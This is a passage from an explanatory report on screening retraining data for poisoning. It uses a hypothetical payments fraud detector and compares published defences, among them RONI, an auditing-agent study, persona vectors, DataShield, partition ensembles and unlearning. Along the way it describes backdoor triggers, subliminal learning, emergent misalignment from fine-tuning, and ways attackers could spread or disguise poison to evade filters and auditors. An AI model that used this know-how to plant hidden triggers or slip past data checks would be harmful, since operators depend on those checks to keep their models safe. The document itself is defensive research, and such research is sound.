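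Suppose thieves have been buying gift cards through a new app for four weeks. If the firm used Cretu and colleagues' vote with 52 weekly slices, four micro-models would have been trained on the scheme and the other 48 would probably flag it. Its score would then be about 0.92, and the firm would delete its only examples of the new fraud. The neighbour filter could also remove them, because the first few frauds would be surrounded mostly by honest gift-card purchases, so their "fraud" labels would look wrong. Müller and colleagues expect their filter to do worse when one label is much rarer than the other, as is usual with fraud.

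Some security standards include this kind of deletion. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security, has drafted a requirement to check training data for suspicious, unexpected values and remove the anomalous entries. An operator who followed it strictly could remove the first examples of each new type of fraud.

The problem gets worse as the model gets older. If the firm always compares a new batch with the last data it admitted, each refusal leaves the comparison further out of date and makes the next refusal more likely. If it adds refused batches to the comparison instead, an attacker can make poison look normal by sending it every week. How much harm a wrong refusal does depends on how fast fraud changes, but a strict filter is most likely to refuse data when retraining on it would help the detector most.

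### Ways to tell change from poison

The firm could have people review the records the filter flags. An investigator who sees 30 gift-card frauds can call the customers to find out whether the scheme is real. But nobody can carefully review 1,600 flagged records a week. Müller and colleagues suggest sorting the records so that reviewers see those with the least likely labels first.

Cretu and colleagues propose an automated version of this review, in which suspicious packets go to a closely monitored copy of the server that shows whether an attack takes effect. One such copy is about 44 times slower than the real server, but if only 0.1% of harmless packets go there, the average delay rises by only about 4%. A slow second check can therefore be practical when the first filter rarely flags clean data. The Czech filter stopped 15.5% of clean data, which would be too much to send to such a slow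 check.

Another option is to compare the customers' reports with a trusted sample. The firm's own investigators supply 2,000 records a week, and if gift-card fraud is rising in those records too, the change in the customers' reports is probably real. The sample has to be recent, because the new fraud would look as unusual against last year's trusted records as it does against last year's training data. Keeping the sample up to date takes work, and Security Boulevard's *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2026) lists dependence on reserved clean data among the main weaknesses of existing poison detectors. Trusted records don't guarantee a better filter either, since the two filters that used them in Müller and colleagues' comparison caught less poison than the two that did not.

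The attacker's aim can sometimes help identify poisoned data. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2018) studies spammers who send emails full of ordinary words from addresses already known for spam. The spam filter retrains on these emails as spam and starts blocking ordinary mail. The paper's defence splits the spam into two groups when the data justifies it, and discards the group that mostly resembles ordinary mail. With up to 100,000 attack emails added to about 8,000 real ones, accuracy stayed around 90%, while a standard filter's accuracy fell quickly beyond 20,000. Miller and colleagues expect that attack emails would also look more like ordinary mail than new spam does, which would help separate poisoning from drift, but they left this for later work. This comparison would be less useful against fraud, because thieves already try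 to make their payments look ordinary.

The firm can also run its comparisons by subgroup. A software fault at the bank should affect only the bank's records, while a real crime wave should usually appear in the investigators' records too. Small attacks are easier to see in small groups. If all 50 of the $413.27 records went through one shop with 400 other payments that week, they could move the shop's figures by up to 11 percentage points. Chance would produce a gap above about 6.5 points only one week in twenty. But a firm that checked 100 shops this way would get about five false alarms a week, and a thief could avoid the check by spreading the records over many shops.

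## Judging data by its effect on a trial model

A thief who spreads his records over many shops can pass every comparison with old data, but he gains nothing unless the records change what the detector does. The third way to gate retraining is therefore to judge a batch by how it changes a trial model.

The appearance of training data can be a poor guide to its effect on a model. In the Czech malware study, the lightest alteration did the most damage. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found a larger mismatch between appearance and effect in language models. They fine-tuned a model (trained a finished model further on a small dataset) on wrong answers to maths problems. As the answers became more absurd, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%, although nothing in the data was harmful to read.

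The researchers then trained the model on false versions of 12 news facts, each presented in two ways. One dataset told the model to assert the false fact, and the other described a world in which it was true. Training on both showed that the first did more damage for 11 of the 12 facts. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.2%, although both caught 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

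### Testing one record at a time

The best-known method of this kind is Reject on Negative Impact, or RONI. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, proposed it for SpamBayes, a filter that an organisation might retrain every week on the mail it receives. To test one candidate message, the operator does the following:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing pool.
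2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and a second on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Count the test messages that each filter gets wrong.
4. Do this five times with fresh draws, and average the difference.
5. Reject the candidate if it makes the filter much worse on average.

As a formula:

impact = average of (errors with the candidate − errors without it)

The training set is tiny, which helps. One message among 21 can change the filter noticeably, while one among 10,000 usually can't.

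Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and 105 attack emails designed to make the filter block legitimate mail of all kinds. It flagged every attack email and none of the ordinary spam. Each attack email made the filter lose an average of at least 6.8 of the roughly 25 legitimate messages in each test set, while no ordinary spam message made it lose more than 4.4. Any threshold between the two figures therefore separated the groups perfectly, but the gap is fairly narrow, and the researchers found it in the same messages they would use to set the threshold. They call the experiment preliminary.

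RONI could not tell ordinary spam from the emails used in a second kind of attack, which aims to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The test messages came from mail already received, so the error count did not include the damage to the future email. The payments firm would have the same problem with a backdoor for payments of $413.27.

RONI also did poorly in later tests against targeted attacks. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), it corrected none of the targeted errors on either of two tasks, detecting Android malware and predicting which software flaws criminals would exploit. On the malware task it often ran out of time, so that result covers only the 97 successful attacks for which it finished. A variant that looked at the attacker's target corrected 15% and 40% of the errors on the two tasks. However, a defender would rarely know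 the target, and the variant also made the flaw predictor much less accurate overall.

RONI tests each record alone, so it misses harm that an attacker spreads over many records. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) describes a similar failure in models that predict quantities such as house prices. RONI can find only outliers with a large effect on the model, and the poisoned records in that study resembled normal data.

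The method also requires a lot of computation. The payments firm would need five extra training runs for each record, or 50,000 a week, even if it reused the five filters trained without the candidate. That is practical when each run uses 20 short records and a simple model. On the house-price data, RONI took about 16 seconds, which is reasonable, although the fastest defence took 0.02 seconds. For a neural network that classifies images, *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* puts the requirement at more than 50,000 training runs for each level of impact tested, and does not attempt it.

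### Training on the whole batch

Grouping records by source, as Baracaldo and colleagues do, would avoid most of these runs. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) applies the idea to systems in which many participants each train a copy of a shared model and send it back. The operator measures how much each contribution raises the error on a validation set and discards the ones that raise it most. A version that used the model's loss, a finer measure than its count of errors, stopped the attacks in some cases.

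*Dancing in the Dark* (2018) varied the RONI threshold from 0.5% to 5% in another multi-party system. Lower thresholds removed attackers sooner, so the model recovered faster, but they also raised the risk of removing honest participants.

For a weekly batch, the firm needs only one or two full training runs. It trains the trial detector where it cannot reach live payments, then runs both the trial detector and the deployed one on the same fixed set of test payments. If the code has changed since last week, the firm should also train a second detector with the new code but without the new batch. Any difference between the two new detectors then comes from the batch or from chance.

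Chance alone can produce a surprisingly large difference between two detectors' scores. Suppose the test set contains 400 frauds, of which the deployed detector catches 340 (85%) and the trial detector 328 (82%). Suppose also that they disagree on 60 frauds, with the deployed detector alone catching 36 and the trial detector alone catching 24. If the detectors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 15% of the time, so the firm would need more test frauds to be confident that the batch did harm. With 4,000 frauds and the same proportions, the fall would clearly be real.

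Keeping the test set fixed makes results comparable from week to week, but it also favours detectors that do well on older frauds. A detector newly trained on gift-card fraud may do slightly worse on last year's frauds and much better on this month's. The firm therefore needs recent test payments as well, ideally supplied by its own investigators and kept out of training.

A larger or newer test set does not solve the problem that made RONI fail. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) points out that many methods assume corrupt data will affect performance on the test set, which may not hold for poisoning. A study of fine-tuning services directly measured how much a fixed test misses. In these services, the customer supplies the data and the provider has to decide whether the resulting model is safe to deploy.

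### The auditing-agent study

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, had a language model investigate each training job and give it a risk score from 0 to 10. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, could read individual training records, get a summary of the whole dataset, ask the original and fine-tuned models the same question, and run code. It could also run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, unchanged or adapted to what it found in the data.

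The researchers tested 13 jobs, all on OpenAI models. Five were benign and eight were adversarial, including a backdoor, a case of subliminal learning and one whose dataset had only 1% adversarial records. They audited each job 20 times with each set of tools, for 160 adversarial and 100 benign audits per set and over 1,400 in all. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets. In two others it flagged some records, but these came from the ordinary data the researchers had used as a base.

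The detection rates below are shares of the 160 adversarial audits.

| Tools available to the auditor | At 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training records only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Records and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Records, questions and fixed test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
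| Records, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Records, questions, adapted test and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these, plus running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The first row is the closest to a plain trial-training gate, and it is a weak check. Most of the altered models answered the fixed requests safely because the harmful behaviour appeared only in response to certain kinds of request. The auditor did better when it could read the records, guess what the data was meant to teach, and test the model for it. If an analyst at the payments firm noticed 50 records of $413.27 marked "honest", she could likewise take known frauds, change their amounts to $413.27, and see whether the trial detector missed them.

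A single audit can change the results in the 0% and 1% columns, because there were only 100 benign audits. With all the tools, the 1% column corresponds to a threshold of 9. The rates imply that 80 of the 160 adversarial audits scored exactly 9, as did one benign audit. A threshold of 9 therefore detects 56.2% of the adversarial cases with one false alarm, while raising it to 10 removes the false alarm but cuts detection to 6.2%. A single benign audit probably also explains the second-to-last row. Losing the ability to run code is unlikely by itself to cut detection from 56.2% to 4.2%, but one benign audit with a top score would. The choice of threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

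One false alarm in 100 audits is also compatible with a true rate of about 5%, even if the audits were independent. They were not fully independent because they covered only five benign jobs, and a sixth job might produce false alarms every time or never.

Some of the false alarms had a reasonable basis. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its replies were not very useful. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so an auditor who finds every weakness will find some in benign models too. The provider then has to decide whether to look for bad intentions or bad results. That decision is easier for a retraining gate, because the gate has to stop accidents as well as attacks.

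With the full set of tools, auditors caught every attack at least some of the time. Subliminal learning was the hardest to catch. When auditors could only read the training records and question the models, having an eleventh auditor review the reports of ten others and investigate further raised detection with no false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%.

An audit with those two tools took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning. Egler and colleagues consider the detector too weak for production because attackers would still often get through. Models much stronger than Claude Sonnet 4 are now available, and a repeat of the study with one of them would probably catch more attacks. But attackers have better models too, and they could fill a dataset with text meant to mislead the auditor. The researchers' attempts to distract it failed, but they think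 a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### Predicting the effect without training

A trial run on a large language model can be expensive, so several groups have tried to predict its result from the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a text. If a batch would push the model towards some behaviour, the activations it produces before any training may show signs of that.

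Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, call this task Data2Behavior. Their method has the current model read every training record and keeps the activations at the last word or word fragment. It averages these over all n records:

h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

The method then puts test questions to the same model, and adds a multiple of this average to the model's own activations a in every layer:

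new a = a + α × h

The number α sets the strength of the push. The prediction, made without any training, is the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour, such as naming the panda as the model's favourite animal.

The researchers tested the method on datasets that shift a model's preferences although neither people nor language models can see anything in them about the preferred subject. A keyword search and a GPT-4o judge both predicted no effect at all. For Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, the results were mixed:

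| Preferred subject | Before training | Predicted | Observed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |

The method predicted the direction of the change correctly in three of four cases, and its size roughly correctly in two. For Reagan, it predicted a modest rise, but the trained model named him almost every time. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the preference nearly vanished. Training on ordinary data also reduced the preference for New York, so the fall may have had little to do with the hidden content. The method only adds the average of the data to the activations, so it has no obvious way to predict such a fall.

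A gate needs at least to reliably give worse datasets higher scores. Wang and colleagues also measured how often the model gave unsafe responses to attack prompts after training on each of four other datasets. The rate before training was 40.75%.

| Dataset | Predicted unsafe rate | Observed unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions without safety topics | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Instructions with safety topics | 47.25% | 41.85% |
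| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

The method orders the datasets correctly within each pair, but it ranks both instruction datasets above both code datasets, and the observed order is the reverse. A gate that refused anything above 46% would have refused the two instruction datasets and admitted the secure code, the only one that actually ended above 46%. The observed rates are close together, so some of this may be noise, but a gate would often have to separate similarly close datasets.

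Choosing α is another problem. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and used the best result as the prediction. An operator who has not trained on the data has no outcome to compare the predictions with, and so cannot tell which value is best. The prediction can change sharply with α. With 32 of the Reagan records, it was 18.8% when α was 1 and 21.4% when α was 2, but fell to 3.2% when α was 3, because too strong a push makes the model produce nonsense.

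The method scores only whole datasets, and every record in the preference datasets carried the bias. Wang and colleagues expect data in which only some records are biased to be harder to score. If 100 of the payments firm's 10,000 records were tainted, they would contribute only 1% of the average. The method saves a moderate amount of computing time. On Qwen3-14B, a prediction took about 450 seconds, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 seconds for training.

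### Persona vectors

Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors looks for particular traits. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil" or "sycophantic". Researchers find such a direction by comparing the activations when the model shows the trait with those when it doesn't. To screen a training record, the method compares the answer in the record with the answer the model would have given by itself. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula:

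score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector, x is the question, y is the answer in the training data, and y′ is the model's own answer. The dot product counts only movement in the direction of v. A training answer that is much more "evil" than the model's own gets a high score, since training on it would pull the model that way. An operator can rank records by score or average the scores over a batch.

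Kowal and colleagues show that this formula is a simplified influence function. Like RONI, influence functions estimate how one record changes the model, but they use calculus instead of retraining. The simplification ignores how a change to the model's parameters on one text carries over to other texts. Scoring 1,000 records took 142 seconds with the persona formula and 1,161 seconds with influence functions, not counting some compute-heavy preparation that influence functions need. A still simpler version, which leaves out the model's own answer, took 57 seconds.

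The simplest version did very well on a public collection of conversations between people and an assistant. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3, on a scale of 0 to 100. Training on only the safest 5% gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. Both versions did worse when the training data was far from the trait. For example, the simplest version sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful records when the data contained mistakes in maths problems.

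Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested persona vectors on their false facts. Both false datasets scored higher than true ones for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the vectors detected falsehood that the ordinary content filters had missed. But the two versions of each fact got similar scores even though one did more damage, so the scores did not predict how much harm the data would do.

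*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with a related technique. The researchers searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated a model's features for misaligned characters, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably misalign the model, but training on artificial questions and answers derived from the same content did. A gate that refused whatever activated such features would therefore reject a lot of harmless fiction.

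A compromise is to start training and monitor the model's activations as it runs. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) gives 115 neutral prompts to each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) and measures how far its activations have shifted in each trait's direction. An operator could stop the run as soon as they shifted too far.

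### DataShield

*DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) screens data for records that weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. It runs pairs of safe and unsafe replies to harmful requests through three open models, none of which is the one the operator intends to train. In each model, it finds the 16 main directions in the activations for each kind of reply. For a new record, it computes how much of the activation lies along the unsafe directions and subtracts how much lies along the safe ones. The risk score is the average over the three models and runs from −1 to 1.

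Using several directions seems to help. When Wu and colleagues replaced them with a single average direction for each kind of reply, the success rate of harmful requests against one model rose from 7.6% to 19.3%.

The main experiment removed the highest-scoring 20% of records from two popular instruction datasets, then trained four models on the rest. Averaged over the models, datasets and two tests, harmful requests succeeded 48.0% of the time after training on all the data and 42.4% after removing a random 20%. The best earlier filter brought this down to 23.7%, and DataShield to 15.1%. The models' usefulness hardly changed. A finer version, which keeps all the records but ignores their riskiest passages during training, did about equally well, at 14.9%.

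These are strong results for cleaning a dataset, but DataShield does not determine whether the dataset needs cleaning. It removes a fifth of whatever it receives, so the payments firm would lose 2,000 records from a clean batch of 10,000. A gate would need a fixed threshold on the score and a measured false positive rate, but Wu and colleagues designed their main experiment to compare filters at the same removal rate. The method also relies on resemblance to known unsafe replies, so it might miss a backdoor that has nothing to do with refusing harmful requests.

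### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it scores | Reported or expected cost | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RONI | Single records | Over 50,000 training runs on one image task | Harm outside the test set, or spread over many records |
| Trial model with fixed tests | Whole batches | One or two training runs | Behaviour that the tests do not trigger |
| Auditing agent | Whole batches | One training run, plus about $1 for a basic audit | Behaviour the auditor does not think to test |
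| Data2Behavior | Whole datasets | About 450 seconds on Qwen3-14B | A small tainted share, and the size of the effect |
| Persona vectors | Records or whole datasets | 142 seconds per 1,000 records | Traits without a vector, and how much harm follows |
| DataShield | Records and passages | 64 minutes for about 14,000 records | Harm unrelated to refusing harmful requests |

The compute requirements were measured on different machines and models, so only large differences between them mean much. The last three methods were also built for language models, while the payments firm's detector works on amounts, shops and dates. The detector is probably small enough to retrain with little compute, so the firm would do better to train a trial model and have an analyst probe it.

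Even for a large language model, skipping the trial run saves training only when the gate would have refused the batch. If the batch passes, the operator can release the trial model, so the training was needed anyway. An operator that refuses one batch in twenty would waste about 5% of its training budget on trial runs, and a fast screen could save at most that much. The screen would be more useful to an operator that has many candidate datasets and intends to use few of them.

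## Admitting doubtful data and limiting the damage

All the checks described so far miss some attacks, and a stricter threshold would make the payments firm reject more good data. The fourth view is that the firm should expect some poisoned data to get in, train so that a few bad records can't do much harm, and release each new detector in a way it can undo.

### Splitting the data among many models

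The best-known way to tolerate bad records comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. It works as follows:

1. Choose a number of sub-models, say 250.
2. Compute a number from each record's contents, and use it to assign the record to one of 250 partitions. The assignment depends on nothing else, so an attacker who adds records cannot move anyone else's.
3. Train one sub-model on each partition, with a fixed record order and random seed, so that the same partition always produces the same sub-model.
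4. Run all 250 sub-models on each new payment, and use the label with the most votes.

A record that an attacker adds or deletes affects one partition, and so at most one vote. This gives a guarantee for each payment:

changes tolerated = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

Suppose the sub-models vote 160 to 90 that a payment is fraud. Each vote that switches narrows the gap of 70 by two, so 35 switches tie the vote at 125 each. The attacker needs 35 or 36 records, depending on how ties are broken.

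Editing an existing record counts as two changes, because the edited version may go to a different partition. The guarantee then covers only 17 edits. If the attacker can change only labels, the firm can assign records to partitions without using the label, and the guarantee again covers about 35 edits.

The calculation assumes the worst case, that one bad record is enough to change a sub-model's vote. Even when it shows that poison did not change the answer, the answer may still be wrong. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee extends to backdoors if the trigger doesn't work on a model trained without the poison. The thief's 50 records of $413.27 would reach about 45 of the 250 partitions if they landed at random. If all 45 sub-models switched, a vote of 160 to 90 for fraud would become 115 to 135 and the payment would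 go through, but a vote of 200 to 50 would become 155 to 95 and still block it.

For a model that retrains every week, the limit applies to the whole training set. If the firm keeps its old records, a thief who adds one record a week will pass 35 records in about eight months.

### What the guarantee costs

Each sub-model is trained on only a small part of the data, so it is less accurate. Levine and Feizi measured this on three image collections. The last column below shows how many training images could be added or deleted with the ensemble still provably right on half of the test images.

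| Images | Sub-models | Accuracy without attack | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

Digits are easy to learn from a few examples, so splitting the data reduces accuracy only slightly. With 250 sub-models on the photos, each one trained on about 200 images and was right only 35% of the time. Adding sub-models for the photos reduced both the accuracy and the guarantee.

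The guarantee also makes the payments firm's ensemble slow to learn from genuine records. If the sub-models vote 160 to 90 that a certain gift-card purchase is honest, 35 bad records cannot change the result, but neither can 30 genuine examples of gift-card fraud.

### Newer results

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger guarantees by using each record in several sub-models. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the sub-models learn from as few examples as any model could.

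Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, question whether a strong guarantee needs many sub-models. They calculate how many changed labels each sub-model can withstand, instead of assuming that one can change its prediction. In one setting on small photos, 10 sub-models tolerated 219 changed labels for the median image, and 1,000 sub-models tolerated 173. A single model trained on all the data sometimes had a better guarantee than the corresponding ensemble. These results don't cover attackers who add new records, and the main calculations are exact only for infinitely wide neural networks.

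Some kinds of data are hard to split into partitions. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks of linked items. When the attacker could change both labels and links, the researchers could use only about 10 partitions and got almost no useful guarantee against even one change.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) fine-tuned 500 copies of a small language model to pick the right software tool for a request. Each copy trained on 100 of the 50,000 examples. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to change the ensemble's choice. The ensemble was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

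Training and setting up the 500 copies took under two hours on one graphics processor, but answering a request took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. All the copies also start from the same pre-trained model, so poison in its training data would reach every copy. Splitting that data too would leave each copy with a small fraction of the text a good language model needs, and giving each copy enough separate text would multiply the cost of training.

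The ensembles did better in practice than the proofs guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a dataset of human preferences, far more than any guarantee for 20 sub-models could cover. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against the ensemble. Attackers who know about the ensemble might do better.

### Sending the riskiest records to one sub-model

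Bena, Anisetti and colleagues at the University of Milan combine this approach with risk scores in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (2025). They score every record but remove none, because filters also discard clean data. Three indicators measure how close a record lies to the boundary between the two labels, how far it is from neighbours with the same label, and how far it is from the centre of its own class. The risk score is the number of indicators that flag the record. The best version sends all the records with the highest score to one sub-model and spreads the rest evenly. With nine sub-models, the most doubtful records influence one vote in nine.

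The researchers relabelled some spam emails as legitimate and measured recall, the share of spam that the model catches. Across all tests on the spam dataset, the best version raised recall by an average of 0.020 over a single plain model, compared with 0.014 for ordinary partitioning. When they poisoned 6% or more of the data, the gain was 0.047. At 5% or less, the risk-based versions were on average slightly worse than the plain model, so the firm would probably gain nothing in a week when 1% of its records (100 out of 10,000) were tainted. The researchers also set the indicators' cut-offs separately for each of their two attacks, but a real defender would not know which attack to expect.

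They also ran a test in which the poisoned records were known exactly. On the spam data, sending those records to one sub-model gave a recall of 0.845, but deleting them gave 0.874. Tolerating poison is therefore a second-best choice for when the operator can't identify it. On a second dataset, about molecules, the ensemble did worse than the plain model even with this information (0.722 against 0.793). That dataset was small, and the poison was concentrated in a few regions of it.

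### Giving a doubtful batch less weight

The firm can also admit a batch and let it change the model less. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse models that learn from one batch after another, with a penalty for moving away from the previous model. When the model is a single number, the update is:

new estimate = (batch's estimate + H × old estimate) / (1 + H)

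H is the strength of the penalty. At H = 0 the new batch replaces everything learned before, and at H = 3 it gets a quarter of the weight. The weight shrinks as H grows, and an infinite H amounts to refusing the batch.

Hu and Duan then ask under which attacks a model trained this way still approaches the right answer as batches accumulate. They call an attack "consistent" if it pushes the model in a particular direction and "inconsistent" if its pushes average out to zero.

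| Batches attacked | Size of each attack | Direction | Can the method survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share | Limited | Consistent | No guarantee |
| A fixed share | Unlimited | Either | No guarantee |
| A fixed number in total | Unlimited | Either | Yes, by detecting and discarding |
| A fixed share | Limited | Inconsistent | Yes, by adjusting the penalty |

The first row holds because, if the attacker adds the same error to every batch, the estimate settles at the truth plus that error. The only way to avoid this is to give new batches so little weight that the model never corrects its own starting mistakes. A spammer who reports spam as legitimate every week makes this kind of attack, and down-weighting alone will not stop him.

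Against rare attacks, the defence compares the last two updates in a way that cancels out the influence of earlier ones. If the resulting score is far above its recent average, the operator discards both updates, because either batch could be the poisoned one. In tests on two image tasks, with 10 of 100 batches poisoned, this caught every attack. On one of the tasks, the attacks had not shown up in the model's accuracy. Against frequent attacks of limited size and no consistent direction, the defence raises the penalty for the features where poison would move the model most.

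These results concern attacks on general accuracy, so they don't cover backdoors. The guarantees are also for linear models whose correct answer never changes, whereas fraud changes all the time.

A simpler form of down-weighting works within a batch. The customers' 3,000 reports make up 30% of the week's records. If the firm gives each report a weight of 0.26 in training, their share of the total weight falls to about 10% without discarding any. But a flexible model may still learn the $413.27 rule from low-weight records, because few other records contradict it.

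A cap limits how much any one source can contribute. If the firm accepts at most five reports a week from each account, the thief needs ten accounts to submit 50 records. This helps only if accounts are hard to create. Caps also work well with partitions. If the firm assigns records by customer account, everything from one account goes to the same sub-model, and the guarantee covers 35 dishonest accounts instead of 35 records. This scheme doesn't suit the partner bank, because all 5,000 of its records would go to one sub-model, which has a single vote.

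### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the new detector handles a small share of payments at first. How much this saves depends on how soon the firm notices a problem. Suppose the $400,000 loss from a tainted batch builds up evenly over four weeks, and the new detector handles 5% of payments in the first week and all of them after that. If the firm spots the fault by the end of the first week, it loses $5,000 instead of $100,000. If it takes the full four weeks, it loses $305,000, not much less than $400,000. A small release also produces fewer bad outcomes, which makes a fault harder to notice, and a thief can wait for the full release before using his backdoor.

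Rollback requires old copies of both the model and its training data. *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, advises keeping versions of both and recording who changed the data and when. If the payments firm restored only the old detector, the next Monday's training run would include the poisoned records again. The bad detector's mistakes can also get into later batches if fraud it passed ends up labelled "honest", much as OpenAI's goblins got into the next model's training data.

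Going back to an earlier model also means using an outdated one. If the firm discovers in June that a batch from early May was poisoned, the last safe detector will not have been trained on any of the past month's frauds. The firm could use it as a stopgap while it retrains on everything except the bad batch.

### Removing a batch's influence afterwards

Retraining can be expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to remove the influence of particular records from a model, an approach called machine unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exact unlearning as producing a model statistically identical to one retrained without those records. Approximate methods produce a model that is only close to the retrained one. Unlearning requires the operator to identify exactly which records to remove.

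Partitions reduce the computation needed for exact removal. To remove 50 known records, the firm needs to retrain at most 50 of its 250 sub-models, but to remove a whole weekly batch, it would need to retrain all of them.

The approximate methods are quick, but it is doubtful that they reliably remove poison. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) adjusts a text-summarising model so that it fits the flagged records worse, which takes 30 to 40 minutes for about 1,000 records. The method returns to an earlier checkpoint if the summaries get much worse. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) that such methods so far offer little benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varies greatly with the attack, even when the operator has identified all the poison.

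Newer methods can remove a backdoor but may damage the model. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) tested its method on an image model with a backdoor that always worked. With 2% of the training data poisoned, the method cut the backdoor's success rate to 2.1%, but accuracy fell from 95.8% to 90.8%. With 10% poisoned, accuracy fell to 77.7%. A rival method did less damage at 2%, but at 10% it reduced accuracy to 18.2%.

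Even full retraining fails if the firm has found only some of the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of a training set, then retrained without the bad records they treated as known. Removing 80% of the bad records did not eliminate the harm. Retraining is not always the best option, since one approximate unlearning method removed a simple backdoor when only 10% of the poison was known. However, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing methods generally get much worse once the known share drops below 80%.

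### What the firm must record in advance

None of these measures works without records that the firm made before the trouble started.

| Measure | What the firm needs to have recorded |
|---|---|
| Partitioned training | Each record's partition, plus the training order and random seeds |
| Down-weighting | Each record's source and the weight it received |
| Source caps | A verified account or supplier for each record |
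| Staged release | Which version judged each payment, and how the payment turned out |
| Rollback | Earlier models, with the code and data that produced them |
| Removal afterwards | Exactly which records each version trained on, and where they came from |

### Whether the firm still needs a gate

The partition guarantees are too small to replace a gate. They cover a few records for hard tasks and a few hundred for easy ones, but a single fault can affect thousands. If the partner bank sends all 5,000 amounts in cents, bad records will reach every sub-model. Comparing the amounts with last month's would stop that file in seconds.

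Staged release and rollback justify a looser threshold for some batches because they reduce severity. Suppose these measures cut the expected loss from a tainted batch from $400,000 to $100,000. A batch with an 8% chance of taint then has a risk score of $8,000, the same as a batch with a 2% chance had before. The firm could accept four times the probability of taint for the same expected loss per batch.

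That reduction applies only to harm that someone notices quickly, such as a formatting fault or a sudden rise in missed fraud. A backdoor can stay hidden until the thief uses it, and perhaps long after, so its severity barely falls. The firm can reasonably be more lenient with batches that look merely faulty, but it should keep a strict threshold when the main worry is a backdoor.

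## How severity scores are set

The payments firm's $400,000 loss from a tainted batch has been an assumption so far. The firm could estimate it like this:

severity = harm per wrong decision × wrong decisions per week × weeks until the firm stops them + cost of repair

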